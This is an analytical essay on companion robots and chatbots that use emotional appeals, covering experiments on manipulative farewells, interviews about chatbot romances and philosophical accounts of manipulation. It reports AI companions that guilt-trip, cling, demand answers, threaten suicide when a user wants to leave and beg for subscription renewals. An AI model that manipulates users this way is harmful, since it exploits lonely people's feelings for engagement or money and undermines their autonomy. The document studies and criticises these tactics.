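| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
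| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | **3.60** | **98** | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | **74** |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The claimed "up to 14×" increase in engagement applies only to the hint about "one more thing", and only to the number of messages. People who got the hint sent 3.37 more messages than those who got a neutral goodbye, a difference of more than 14 times the neutral group's 0.23. The multiple is so large mainly because the neutral group sent almost no messages. The hint kept people in the conversation about 82 seconds longer.

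The hint also had a built-in advantage, because participants had to write back to find out what Jessie had left unsaid. Some of the extra messages just finished a conversation that the hint had reopened.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or interested in a pleasant chat they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used a mediation analysis of these ratings to find feelings that the reply changed and that also predicted how much people went on chatting. Curiosity helped explain why the hint led to more messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five replies, but not the extra time, probably because people stayed only long enough to tell the chatbot off.

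Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. This matters because a maker might otherwise argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The analysis is limited because people rated their feelings after the chat had ended, and because those who felt more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment, which makes the two hard to separate completely.

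Guilt explained none of the effect either, which seems to conflict with Wieringa's results. De Freitas and colleagues think that one brief conversation doesn't create enough closeness for guilt to matter. Someone who has lived with a robot for two years might respond differently to "I need you".

Politeness also kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and a similar share did so even when Jessie had "grabbed" their arm. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

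A more basic limitation is that participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. The experiment therefore shows that a manipulative reply can prolong a conversation, but not how often it would keep people talking when they really want to leave.

### What clinging costs the maker

The most aggressive replies could drive customers away. People who read about the arm-grabbing or the plea were more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to hold the company legally liable. The demand for an answer also made people more likely to say they would quit and complain, but it had no clear effect on whether they held the company liable.

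The hint increased none of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed the tactic and not minded it much. But they were stating their intentions toward an imaginary company after a two-line exchange, and a customer who hears the same tactic every night may be less forgiving.

In the invented example of three farewells, pleading kept owners longer than hinting, but the maker had to choose between more time and fewer complaints. The results with Jessie are more worrying because there was no such trade-off. The hint kept people more than twice as long as the plea and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested farewells for either engagement or customer loyalty could end up choosing the hint.

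### Clinging in longer relationships

A fifteen-minute session with Jessie can't show how people respond to a companion they have known for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Chen and Hiniker sorted the chatbots' behaviour into three groups.

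- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Chatbots pushed the relationship forward, agreed with nearly everything the user said and claimed to be real. One took its user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed.
- **Fostering co-dependency.** They asked for care, promised always to be there and kept asking questions. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.
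- **Violating boundaries.** They were jealous, started quarrels or turned conversations sexual against the user's wishes. One threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. Another would angrily block its user during arguments, and her attempts to make up used up her free messages, so that she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define them as interface designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. A companion's plea, unlike a hidden unsubscribe button, works only if the user notices it and cares.

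Some participants said that such behaviour had affected their decisions. One had second thoughts about deleting an app after it said goodbye. Another had wanted to leave an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters seemed so lifelike, with hands that waved and mouths that moved as they spoke. A robot can make the same movements in the owner's living room. But some people did leave, and six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat.

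We can't tell from these interviews how common such experiences are. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some who had already posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The source of the behaviour is also unclear. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character modelled on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the language model playing that role rather than from a company's plan to keep a customer.

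In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They followed a script from opening an account to cancelling a subscription and marked each deceptive pattern they saw. They recorded 276, many of which hid a price or pushed the user to subscribe.

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", while Linky and Replika asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark but then walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Because the test used one message per app, it shows that such replies occur but not how often. The researchers did not test how users respond to them.

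Some of the features they found also exist in robots. Replika's character keeps a diary, as KATA Friends does, and three of the apps reward users for opening them each day, much as Miko gives children gems. Three apps also divide the "relationship" into levels, and reaching a new level can unlock more intimacy. A robot maker could easily add levels to the app that comes with its robot.

### What carries over to a robot at home?

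The best-supported finding, though also the narrowest, is that a well-timed appeal can delay some people who are about to leave a machine or switch it off. This happened with a robot in a laboratory and with a chatbot online, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one particular device. A companion robot with a language model could say anything the chatbot said.

A robot may also get more chances than a chatbot to make emotional appeals. Most chatbot conversations in the records contained no farewell, so the software had no obvious cue that the user was about to leave. A robot with a camera could see its owner yawn or reach for a coat, and make its appeal before the owner says anything.

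Emotional appeals could become more or less effective over time. A robot's first plea is startling, but by the fiftieth its owner will know that nothing bad happens when they go to bed. A hint about "one more thing" will lose its appeal if the thing is usually dull, although a language model can keep inventing new ones. But an owner who grows attached may find a plea harder to ignore than a stranger would. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but we can infer almost nothing from that about a relationship that lasts for years.

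The participants also differed from many owners. In the Duisburg-Essen experiment, the plea delayed people who were keen on technology or had few negative feelings about robots. People with strongly negative attitudes took about the same time with or without the plea. People who buy a companion robot are probably mostly in the more receptive group, so the average result may understate the effect on them. People who are given one by a care home or a relative may be less receptive. None of these experiments tested an emotional appeal on young children or people with dementia, who are among the main users of companion robots.

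The audit used GPT-4o as a stand-in for users, which makes it a weaker guide to how often real users encounter manipulative farewells. This is less of a problem when asking whether emotional appeals change behavior, because real people responded to Jessie.

None of the studies above followed people who had bought a robot and lived with it, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested emotional appeals in this way. Van Maris and colleagues came closest, but an experimenter controlled Pepper during short visits. A better test would randomly give some homes a robot that lets its owner leave and others one that objects, then record over several months how long owners stayed and whether they were glad they had.

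Such a study might not have to be large. Suppose that, as in Duisburg-Essen, 30% of people gave in to a plea and 2% did the same thing without one. By the formula used earlier for purring and dancing, about 24 homes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the effect at home were smaller, such as 10% against 5%, the study would need about 430 homes in each group. That would be expensive for a university, but a company that already sends software updates to thousands of robots could do it cheaply and would not have to publish the results.

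## When does shaping feelings become manipulation rather than persuasion?

An emotional appeal can change what an owner does without being manipulative. Friends cheer each other up on purpose, composers write sad music to make people sad, and a dog greeting its owner at the door can make a bad day better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples nearer the borderline. An anti-smoking campaign may use a frightening picture that contains no new information, and someone who dresses up for a first date may give an impression that doesn't match how they usually look. It seems odd to call either manipulation.

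A definition of manipulation that covered every appeal to feeling would be too broad. Limiting it to influences that skip a person's thinking entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, could exclude guilt trips, since the target may be thinking hard. Here, persuasion means influence through reasons or feelings that a person can notice, weigh and reject, while coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative. Manipulation differs from both, but philosophers disagree about what sets it apart.

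### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They imagine a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, she knows they are trying to tempt her, so the choice remains hers even if she gives in, and they haven't manipulated her. Suppose instead that other friends hear she plans to drink one evening and, without telling her why, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. If she then stays sober, as she thinks she should, these friends have still manipulated her because they hid their influence.

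An influence can be open even if the person it targets knows no psychology. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet can guess roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warning, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, that reasonable guess would be wrong, and Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to push at least one lever away from its ideal. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel doesn't lie or hide anything,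 but he sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

For Noggle, the ideal that counts is the one the influencer believes in. In an example by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill calls this manipulation, but on Noggle's account it apparently isn't, because the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for robots, since a maker who sincerely believed that people owe their robots love could make owners feel guilty without manipulating them.

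In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses Barnhill's example to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee openly drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, and offers her drinks, because the two are competing for a promotion. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method because it works, and doesn't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to go along. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because the first word suggested laziness and manipulators can plan with great care.

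The fourth account comes from Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at something he thinks will leave the other person unable to resist. Susser and colleagues treat exploiting weaknesses as a common method of manipulation, but they consider hiddenness its only essential feature.

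### Five things a robot might do

Suppose a woman lives alone with a companion robot and knows that it has no feelings. It does five things.

1. It purrs when she strokes it, because its designer thought people would enjoy that.
2. It droops its eyes when she picks up her coat. She takes this for a harmless imitation of a dog, but the maker kept it because it delays people.
3. It reminds her to take her blood-pressure tablets and says that it will be sad if she skips them.
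4. It has learned that she agrees to most suggestions on Sunday evenings, when she is loneliest. It waits until then, leans against her, shows her a photo of an old friend and suggests a call. She doesn't know that it chose the moment.
5. It begs her to renew its subscription so that it won't have to go to sleep. She knows that the company wants the fee.

The table gives the answer each account seems to imply. None of the four accounts was written with these cases in mind, and a small change to a case can reverse the answer.

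| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Unfitting beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Playing on a weakness (Rudinow) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purring when stroked | No | No | No | No |
| Looking sad when she leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using affection to get medicine taken | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Using affection to get a friend telephoned | Yes | No | No | Yes |
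| Begging for a subscription renewal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The purr is harmless on all four accounts because it makes stroking the robot more pleasant, which is a good reason to stroke it. The sad look is manipulative on all four because the woman has misjudged its purpose, her guilt is misplaced since the robot doesn't mind being alone, the maker chose the look only for its effect, and it exploits her fondness.

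### Why the answers differ

The most surprising result is that begging for a renewal isn't manipulation if manipulation must be hidden, though most people would probably call it the worst of the five. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence for open guilt trips in general. In their view, someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her feelings and gives in has either acted on a bad reason or, if she truly couldn't resist, been coerced. They add that an influence can be objectionable on other grounds. Even so, it would be strange if a company could clear itself of manipulation by making its robot beg more blatantly.

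Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case involving Uber, whose app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. They don't count this as manipulation, because drivers could see what the app was doing and it didn't target them individually. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to a driver's unpaid bills. A companion robot could easily cross the same line by saving its plea for the evening when its logs showed that the woman was most upset, without revealing how it had timed the plea.

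Each of the first three accounts gives opposite answers for the phone call and the begging. Noggle and Klenk would have little to object to in the call, because missing an old friend is a fitting emotion for a lonely person and the photo reminds her of a real reason to call. But she doesn't know that the robot picked the hour when she finds it hardest to say no. The first and last accounts are about how an influence gets past someone's defences, while Noggle and Klenk are concerned with whether it leaves her thinking worse, and a robot could do either without the other.

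Noggle's account gives a mixed answer about the tablets, because the robot moves two levers in different directions. If the woman believes that she should take her tablets but can't be bothered, the robot brings her desire closer to its ideal, but it does so by making her feel sorry for a machine, which her situation doesn't call for. On Klenk's simpler account, the robot manipulates her because its sadness would work just as well if the tablets were useless. Klenk would not object if the robot had explained in a friendly voice what untreated high blood pressure can do.

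Rudinow's answers are the least stable because they depend on what counts as a weakness. If attachment to a robot counts, then almost anything an affectionate robot asks for is suspect. If a weakness must be something the maker expects the owner to be unable to resist, then the request about the tablets probably isn't manipulation, since she can leave them in the box.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is either necessary or sufficient for it. Barnhill suggests that in practical disputes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This seems the best way to handle companion robots, because a company can more easily dispute the word "manipulation" than defend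 making customers pity a machine that it knows cannot suffer.

### Levy's moral case for robot love

David Levy, who proposed the brain-scanning robot lover, thinks it would be good to make people love robots. In Sullins's summary, Levy argues that perfect love is a moral good and that robots could give it to people. Levy's robot would always be loyal and would find its owner fascinating. It would also have better social, emotional and intellectual skills than a human friend is likely to have.

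Levy's case is more persuasive when he talks about people who have nobody. According to Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*, he asked a New York audience whether a robot that claims to love you isn't better than being lonely and miserable. "Does it really matter, if you're a happier person?" he said. He dedicated his book to "Anthony", a student who, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, had tried having girlfriends but preferred relationships with computers.

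Turkle draws the opposite lesson from the same student. She thinks people like Anthony need experiences that help them cope with the difficulty of human relationships, and that a robot would let them avoid that practice. Levy replies that there won't be enough people to relieve everyone's loneliness or look after the old. Turkle answers that there would be enough if society paid them properly. Part of this dispute is about public spending, and lonely people need help before it is settled.

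Sullins makes a different objection, that what Levy describes isn't perfect love. He draws on Plato's *Symposium*, in which Socrates presents love as a child of poverty and resource. On Sullins's reading, people enter a relationship only half knowing what they need and learn the rest through the other person's complexity, which can include some pain and rejection. A robot made to its owner's specification leaves out whatever the owner didn't already want. Levy's "friction" setting, which makes the robot argue occasionally, doesn't fully answer the objection, because the owner chooses how much it argues.

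Sullins also argues that the method is wrong regardless of its results. He says today's emotional robots work best by exploiting evolved psychological weaknesses, such as our readiness to accept simulated feelings as real. He thinks this disrespects human agency, a person's ability to direct their own life. That would explain why an owner's happiness doesn't settle whether the method is acceptable. Levy's lonely man might also be happier if someone drugged him into contentment, but he would have good reason to object.

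The argument needs narrowing, though. People also evolved to respond to babies and to grow fond of animals, and Sullins himself says that our bonds with pets helped our species to survive. Melting at the sight of a puppy isn't a worrying weakness. He also thinks that friendly robots that use these responses are permissible and even desirable. It would be more defensible to say that an evolved response becomes a weakness when it misfires, for example when a woman stays at home for the sake of a robot that can't be lonely. This narrower argument would be close to Noggle's view.

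His argument also leaves Levy a possible defense, because most philosophers who discuss manipulation think a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh what is wrong with it. But Levy compares a loving robot only with no company at all. A maker could also build a robot that keeps people company and lets them leave, and Levy would have to show that this robot helps them less than the loving one.

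### Don't human lovers deceive each other too?

According to Sullins, people often object that humans lie to each other all the time, especially about sex and romance, so it is unfair to hold roboticists to a stricter rule. He replies that something can be common in nature without being right, and points out that people have improved their political systems over time. Even if every human relationship rested on lies, he argues, engineers could still try to build something more honest.

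This answers the objection as he states it, but the philosopher Sarah Buss's work supports a stronger version. She argues that manipulation and deception are often harmless and sometimes valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her main example is the cultivation of romantic love, which may require some manipulation. She also denies that a person who governs her own life would reject all such treatment. If Buss is right, lovers' games aren't a bad habit that humanity should outgrow, and Sullins's comparison with politics doesn't apply.

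Emotional manipulation by a robot is more one-sided than manipulation between people. A man who pretends to be less interested in someone than he is can be fooled in return, and he risks getting hurt. A robot risks nothing, and the company behind it can test a line in thousands of homes before using it on a particular owner. Jaap Ham and Andreas Spahn, who study persuasive robots, worry about a related imbalance, since a robot can presumably persuade its user but the user can't persuade the robot.

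Buss's own test also counts against the worst cases. Many people would agree to some flirtation, and might enjoy a robot that acts shy with strangers and warms to its owner. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to feel guilty about going out so that a company can sell another month's subscription. The comparison with human lovers is therefore a reasonable defence of the shy robot, but a weak defence of a robot that begs.

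### Can a robot manipulate someone if it intends nothing?

A robot rewarded for minutes of use may learn to droop its head at bedtime even if nobody planned it. This is hard to call manipulation on two of the accounts. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended to hide the influence. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory among those that define manipulation by the influencer's attitudes. If the robot has no attitudes and its engineers never thought of the droop, nobody has an attitude that could make the droop manipulative.

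The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar algorithm, which tests versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention, and gives several possible answers. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and accept that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, though many people will dislike both options. We could also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent manipulation.

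The last answer fits companion robots well. Human manipulators don't always have a clear plan either. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. A maker that rewards minutes of use and never checks what the robot does to get them seems reckless in this sense. If manipulation required a deliberate plan, such a maker would also have a reason not to check, because once its staff noticed the droop and kept it, they could no longer call it an accident.

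Klenk's account handles learned behaviour most easily. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* places manipulation within non-accidental influence, a category that can include the influence of recommender systems and generative AI. The robot repeats the droop because it worked, so the droop is non-accidental. A system that measures only minutes is also indifferent to reasons by design.

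That makes Klenk's test useful but rather blunt. Suppose the same robot learns to purr because purring makes people stroke it for longer. It has selected the purr with the same indifference as the droop, so the purr now counts as manipulation, although it feels just like the designer's purr to the woman stroking the robot. Klenk could accept this and say that some manipulation is trivial, but then calling a behaviour manipulative on his account doesn't tell us how much to worry about it.

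Outsiders usually can't find out what a company intended, so researchers who audit products often set intent aside. Rauh and colleagues, who studied companion apps rather than robots, counted deceptive patterns regardless of the designer's intent. As a compromise, Susser and colleagues call a strategy a "manipulative practice" if a reasonable person should expect it to lead to manipulation. Given the experiments on chatbot farewells, a maker that rewards a talking robot only for engagement would struggle to claim that clinging was unforeseeable.

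### Robots that push people for a good cause

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to make one option more likely without forbidding the others. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is the usual example. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether companion robots should nudge their owners to be more charitable. They describe how this might work without endorsing it. A robot that knew of heart disease in its owner's family could suggest a donation to the American Heart Association, then show "sad eyes" after a refusal or look happy after a gift. Because it could follow its owner around, it could ask during a meal or a television programme. Its requests would work best if it could detect a "vulnerable moment".

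A robot that nudges its owner to donate to a good cause uses almost the same methods as one that begs for a subscription, though the money goes to a better recipient. Borenstein and Arkin ask who has the moral authority to choose the cause, and what happens if an owner gives so much that she can't pay her bills. They also list ten questions for judging a nudge. Several concern the owner's control, such as whether she is aware of the nudge, whether it engages her reasoning and whether she can avoid it. Others ask who benefits, what happens if she refuses, whether the nudge could become a habit or an addiction, and whether she is especially easy to manipulate.

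The charity robot does badly on this list if it waits for a vulnerable moment to ask, because its owner is unlikely to know why it asked then and someone else gets most of the benefit. The tablet reminder does better because the owner knows the reminder's purpose and is the one who benefits. But Borenstein and Arkin don't say how many bad answers should rule a nudge out, or whether one very good answer can make up for several bad ones.

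A robot has to have some expression on its face when its owner leaves her tablets in the box, and any expression may affect her, but its maker still chooses whether to design that expression to make her feel guilty. Defenders of nudging sometimes argue that influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that a man on a crowded train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

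Manipulation that leads to a good result is still manipulation. Susser and colleagues say the friends who secretly posted articles about alcohol manipulated the martini drinker, even though they helped her do what she thought best. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that such help is wrong because, even if the manipulator wants the other person to be happy, he imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

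Manipulation can still be justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, that may be right on balance, though an honest way would have been better. This suggests that a robot should try honesty first, which may also be safer when medicine is involved. Suppose the robot's owner has stopped taking her tablets because they make her dizzy. If the robot looks sad until she swallows them, she may ignore a symptom that matters, whereas asking why she stopped may lead her to tell her doctor.

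The same charm can work against the owner's interests. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in research on human-robot interaction, describes a study of a robot that kept people company while they drank. The drinkers were more likely to follow its suggestions when it was engaging than when it played a moderating role. Even a well-meaning maker may therefore find that the robot has less influence when it tries to get someone to stop drinking.

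### What body and brain signals would change

If manipulation is hidden influence, measuring an owner's body makes it much easier. She can't easily hide her pulse or brain activity, and she may not know what they reveal. When the robot leans against her, she can't tell whether this is routine or a response to detected stress. Telling her about the sensor would help only partly, because she still wouldn't know which of the robot's habits it had changed. Susser and colleagues also regard manipulation as more worrying the more closely it targets a particular person, and readings from an owner's own body allow very close targeting.

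On Noggle's account, measuring an owner's feelings changes little, because manipulation depends on whether the maker is trying to produce a feeling it thinks is unfitting. A maker can do that with a scanner or with a sad cartoon face. Even a perfect reading of affection would be the wrong guide for a maker who wanted to avoid manipulation, because it would measure how strongly the owner felt but not whether the feeling was appropriate.

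Klenk's account gives the strongest grounds for calling Levy's robot manipulative, because the robot repeats whatever raises its owner's score on the brain scan and never checks whether she has a reason to love it. If frightening her about growing old alone raised the score more than taking her to the ballet, the robot would frighten her. A maker could reduce the problem by limiting the robot to actions the maker could openly justify to her, and using the score only to choose among those.

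If manipulation means exploiting weaknesses, the signals are dangerous because they could reveal an owner's weaknesses, including some she hasn't noticed herself. But they could also protect her, since a robot that detects that she is exhausted or frightened could wait until the next day to ask for money. A robot that exploits her and one that protects her would use the same sensor, so she couldn't tell from wearing it which kind she had bought.

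## Does it help if the owner knows it is a machine and agrees?

Makers of companion robots can answer the charge of manipulation by saying that they have fooled nobody. A buyer knows the robot is a machine, because she orders it from an electronics company and charges it from a wall socket. If she likes it when the robot greets her at the door, and knows that it can't have missed her, it is hard to see why anyone else should object.

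### Why knowing might be enough

People often seek out feelings about things they know aren't real. A novelist who makes readers cry over an invented character hasn't deceived them, and a child can comfort a doll without anyone worrying. Berzuk and colleagues, who are critical of social robots, accept that people form relationships with film and television characters they know don't exist.

Some people want a robot because they know it isn't alive. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes one person who had lost a dog, found it too heartbreaking to get another pet and thought a robot dog would be perfect. Another liked the idea of a pet that "doesn't die in a dozen years".

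A psychological argument also supports the defence. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, describes the view of Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that a robot's emotional cues affect people immediately, before they form any belief about what the robot feels. If so, an owner who smiles when her robot hurries towards her need not believe anything false.

The comparison with fiction works well for a robot that purrs, but less well for one that asks for things. A film character can't ask a viewer to stay another ten minutes, and the film is the same whether or not the viewer cries. A companion robot responds to its owner and may learn from her reaction, and her feelings about it can affect whether she goes out or renews a subscription.

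### Informed people still react

Informed consent, a standard from medicine and research, requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that she will lose a whole organ, so her consent is not informed.

They argue that social robots make such understanding hard to achieve, because the robots work by prompting people to treat them as living things. People do this with very little prompting. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute feelings to moving abstract shapes or even a moving stick. An owner who knows all about her robot's motors and sensors may still react to it socially. Robots can also weaken her independence, because people tend to trust a computer's judgement and feel obliged to respond to a companion.

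If an owner's reaction doesn't depend on a false belief, the maker can produce it without lying, but telling her the truth won't stop it. This is a problem for the defence that she knows the robot is a machine and agrees to use it.

As evidence, Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did a dull task and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, some after repeated protests. But some said they obeyed because they thought a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so they hadn't forgotten that it was a machine. The experiment shows that people can give in to a robot against their wishes, but it doesn't show that they do so because the robot seems alive.

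### Is consent impossible or only harder?

Owners who know a robot is a machine can still react to it emotionally, but they don't have to act on that reaction. Similarly, in a familiar optical illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them, but you can rely on the measurement. When the robot Nao begged students not to switch it off, most of them switched it off anyway.

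Berzuk and colleagues don't conclude that consent is impossible, partly because that conclusion would give designers little to work with. They recommend making a robot's pretence as obvious as possible, and perhaps limiting it to things that matter little to the person's decision. Whether the pretence matters to a decision is a useful test. An owner loses nothing by half-believing that her robot enjoys being stroked, but half-believing that it dreads being put to sleep affects whether she pays the subscription.

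Alcohol is probably a better comparison than surgery. Adults can agree to drink while knowing it will weaken their judgement. But as Berzuk and colleagues point out, the law doesn't leave drinkers entirely responsible for their own safety. A bar makes more money when they drink more, so it has a duty to take steps to keep them safe. Similarly, an owner can agree to live with an affectionate robot without agreeing in advance to everything it might talk her into when she is lonely.

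The owner also can't give informed consent to behaviour that doesn't exist yet. A robot that learns or receives software updates may act next year in ways that nobody could have described when she bought it. Her consent is therefore limited, and covers a purr she heard in the shop much better than a tactic the robot learns later.

### Sparrow's charge of delusion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even a well-informed owner may be deluding herself. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he discusses giving robot pets to lonely older people. He accepts that engineers may one day build robots that produce the same emotional responses as real animals, but denies that affection for such a robot would improve anyone's life.

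Sparrow argues that love and friendship are valuable only when they have a suitable object. A robot has no experiences, so it can't share one with its owner or be loyal to her. She could love it as people love their dogs only if she believed that it loved her back. She may say she knows it is a machine, but Sparrow replies that if she really does love it like a pet, she must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. He thinks people have a weak duty to see the world accurately. Designers act wrongly if they intend their robots to encourage such delusions, and perhaps even if they merely foresee that the robots will.

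He compares robot pets to a virtual-reality machine that lets grandparents in a drab nursing home believe they are dancing at balls and skiing. He says few people would find this an acceptable response to loneliness, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected.

The subconscious belief is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. He infers it from the owner's feelings, but people can grieve for a character in a novel without secretly believing that the character lived. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) also examines how people can have genuine feelings for robot pets that don't seem to warrant them.

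Sparrow makes a stronger case that a robot can't provide what a friend or an animal can, whatever its owner believes. He thinks the demands that make a dog inconvenient are also much of what makes living with one rewarding. A robot never gets hungry, so its owner can't be kind to it by feeding it, as a dog's owner can. Turkle makes a related point about an old woman whose son had chosen not to see her any more. She writes that Paro, the robot seal, "understood nothing," though the woman felt that it understood her.

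Her comfort may still have had value. Sparrow accepts that a family might give an older relative a robot for entertainment, as they might give her a television, but says they have done her a disservice if she starts treating it as a pet. It is hard to see why the same pleasure would lose its value at that point. His objection is more convincing when the family gives her the robot and then visits less often.

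### What a robot fakes and what it hides

Danaher is much more relaxed about fake feelings. He distinguishes three ways in which a robot can mislead people:

- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. A medical robot might mislead a patient about her health to sell her treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals something that the robot does have. It might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

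He argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so his own partner has to judge his love for her by how he behaves. He thinks people should judge robots the same way, a view he calls "ethical behaviourism". If a robot acts consistently, and in enough different ways, as though it cares about its owner, she is justified in responding as if it does. A pair of painted eyes wouldn't meet this standard, because nothing else about the robot suggests that it can see.

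If a robot always looks miserable when its owner leaves, ethical behaviourism seems to give her a reason to stay at home, which is an uncomfortable consequence. Danaher could reply that a robot that shows affection but acts against its owner's interests is a "false friend". How the robot was trained may also be better evidence of its feelings than its behaviour is. If engineers rewarded it for minutes of use, that would explain why it looks miserable even if it feels no misery. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, also disputes this part of Danaher's theory. Berzuk and colleagues object that people may trust a robot too much when it appears more capable than it is.

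Danaher worries far more about hidden state deception, which he calls a form of betrayal. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between "thin" relations, such as a purchase, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. If a company sells a robot as a friend, he argues, it can't avoid those duties by pointing out that the friend is a machine. He suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a woman falls in love with a handsome man whose letters somebody else wrote.

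Danaher's distinction shows the main weakness in the defence that owners know what they are buying. When a robot droops its eyes as its owner picks up her coat, she knows the sadness isn't real. But the robot also conceals its aim of keeping her at home. She wouldn't learn of that aim from a label saying "This robot has no feelings", even though the label would be accurate.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank raise three concerns about sex robots that appear to love their users. Designers may exploit users' emotional vulnerability, deceive them, or make it harder for them to find more meaningful relationships with people. If a man knows that his robot can't love him, only the concern about deception goes away. He may still be lonely enough to be exploited, and may still stop looking for a partner. Nyholm and Frank want developers to take these concerns into account, but they don't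 call for a ban.

### Four levels of pretence

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a scale for how far a robot or chatbot presents itself as a person.

| Level | How the machine presents itself | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | As a machine, with no humanlike features | A silent robot vacuum cleaner |
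| 1: transparent | With humanlike features, but also reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "Remember, I am just a robot" |
| 2: implicit | As having goals of its own, with no correction if users believe it | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3: explicit | As having emotions, desires or a lasting self | A chatbot that tells users it loves and misses them |

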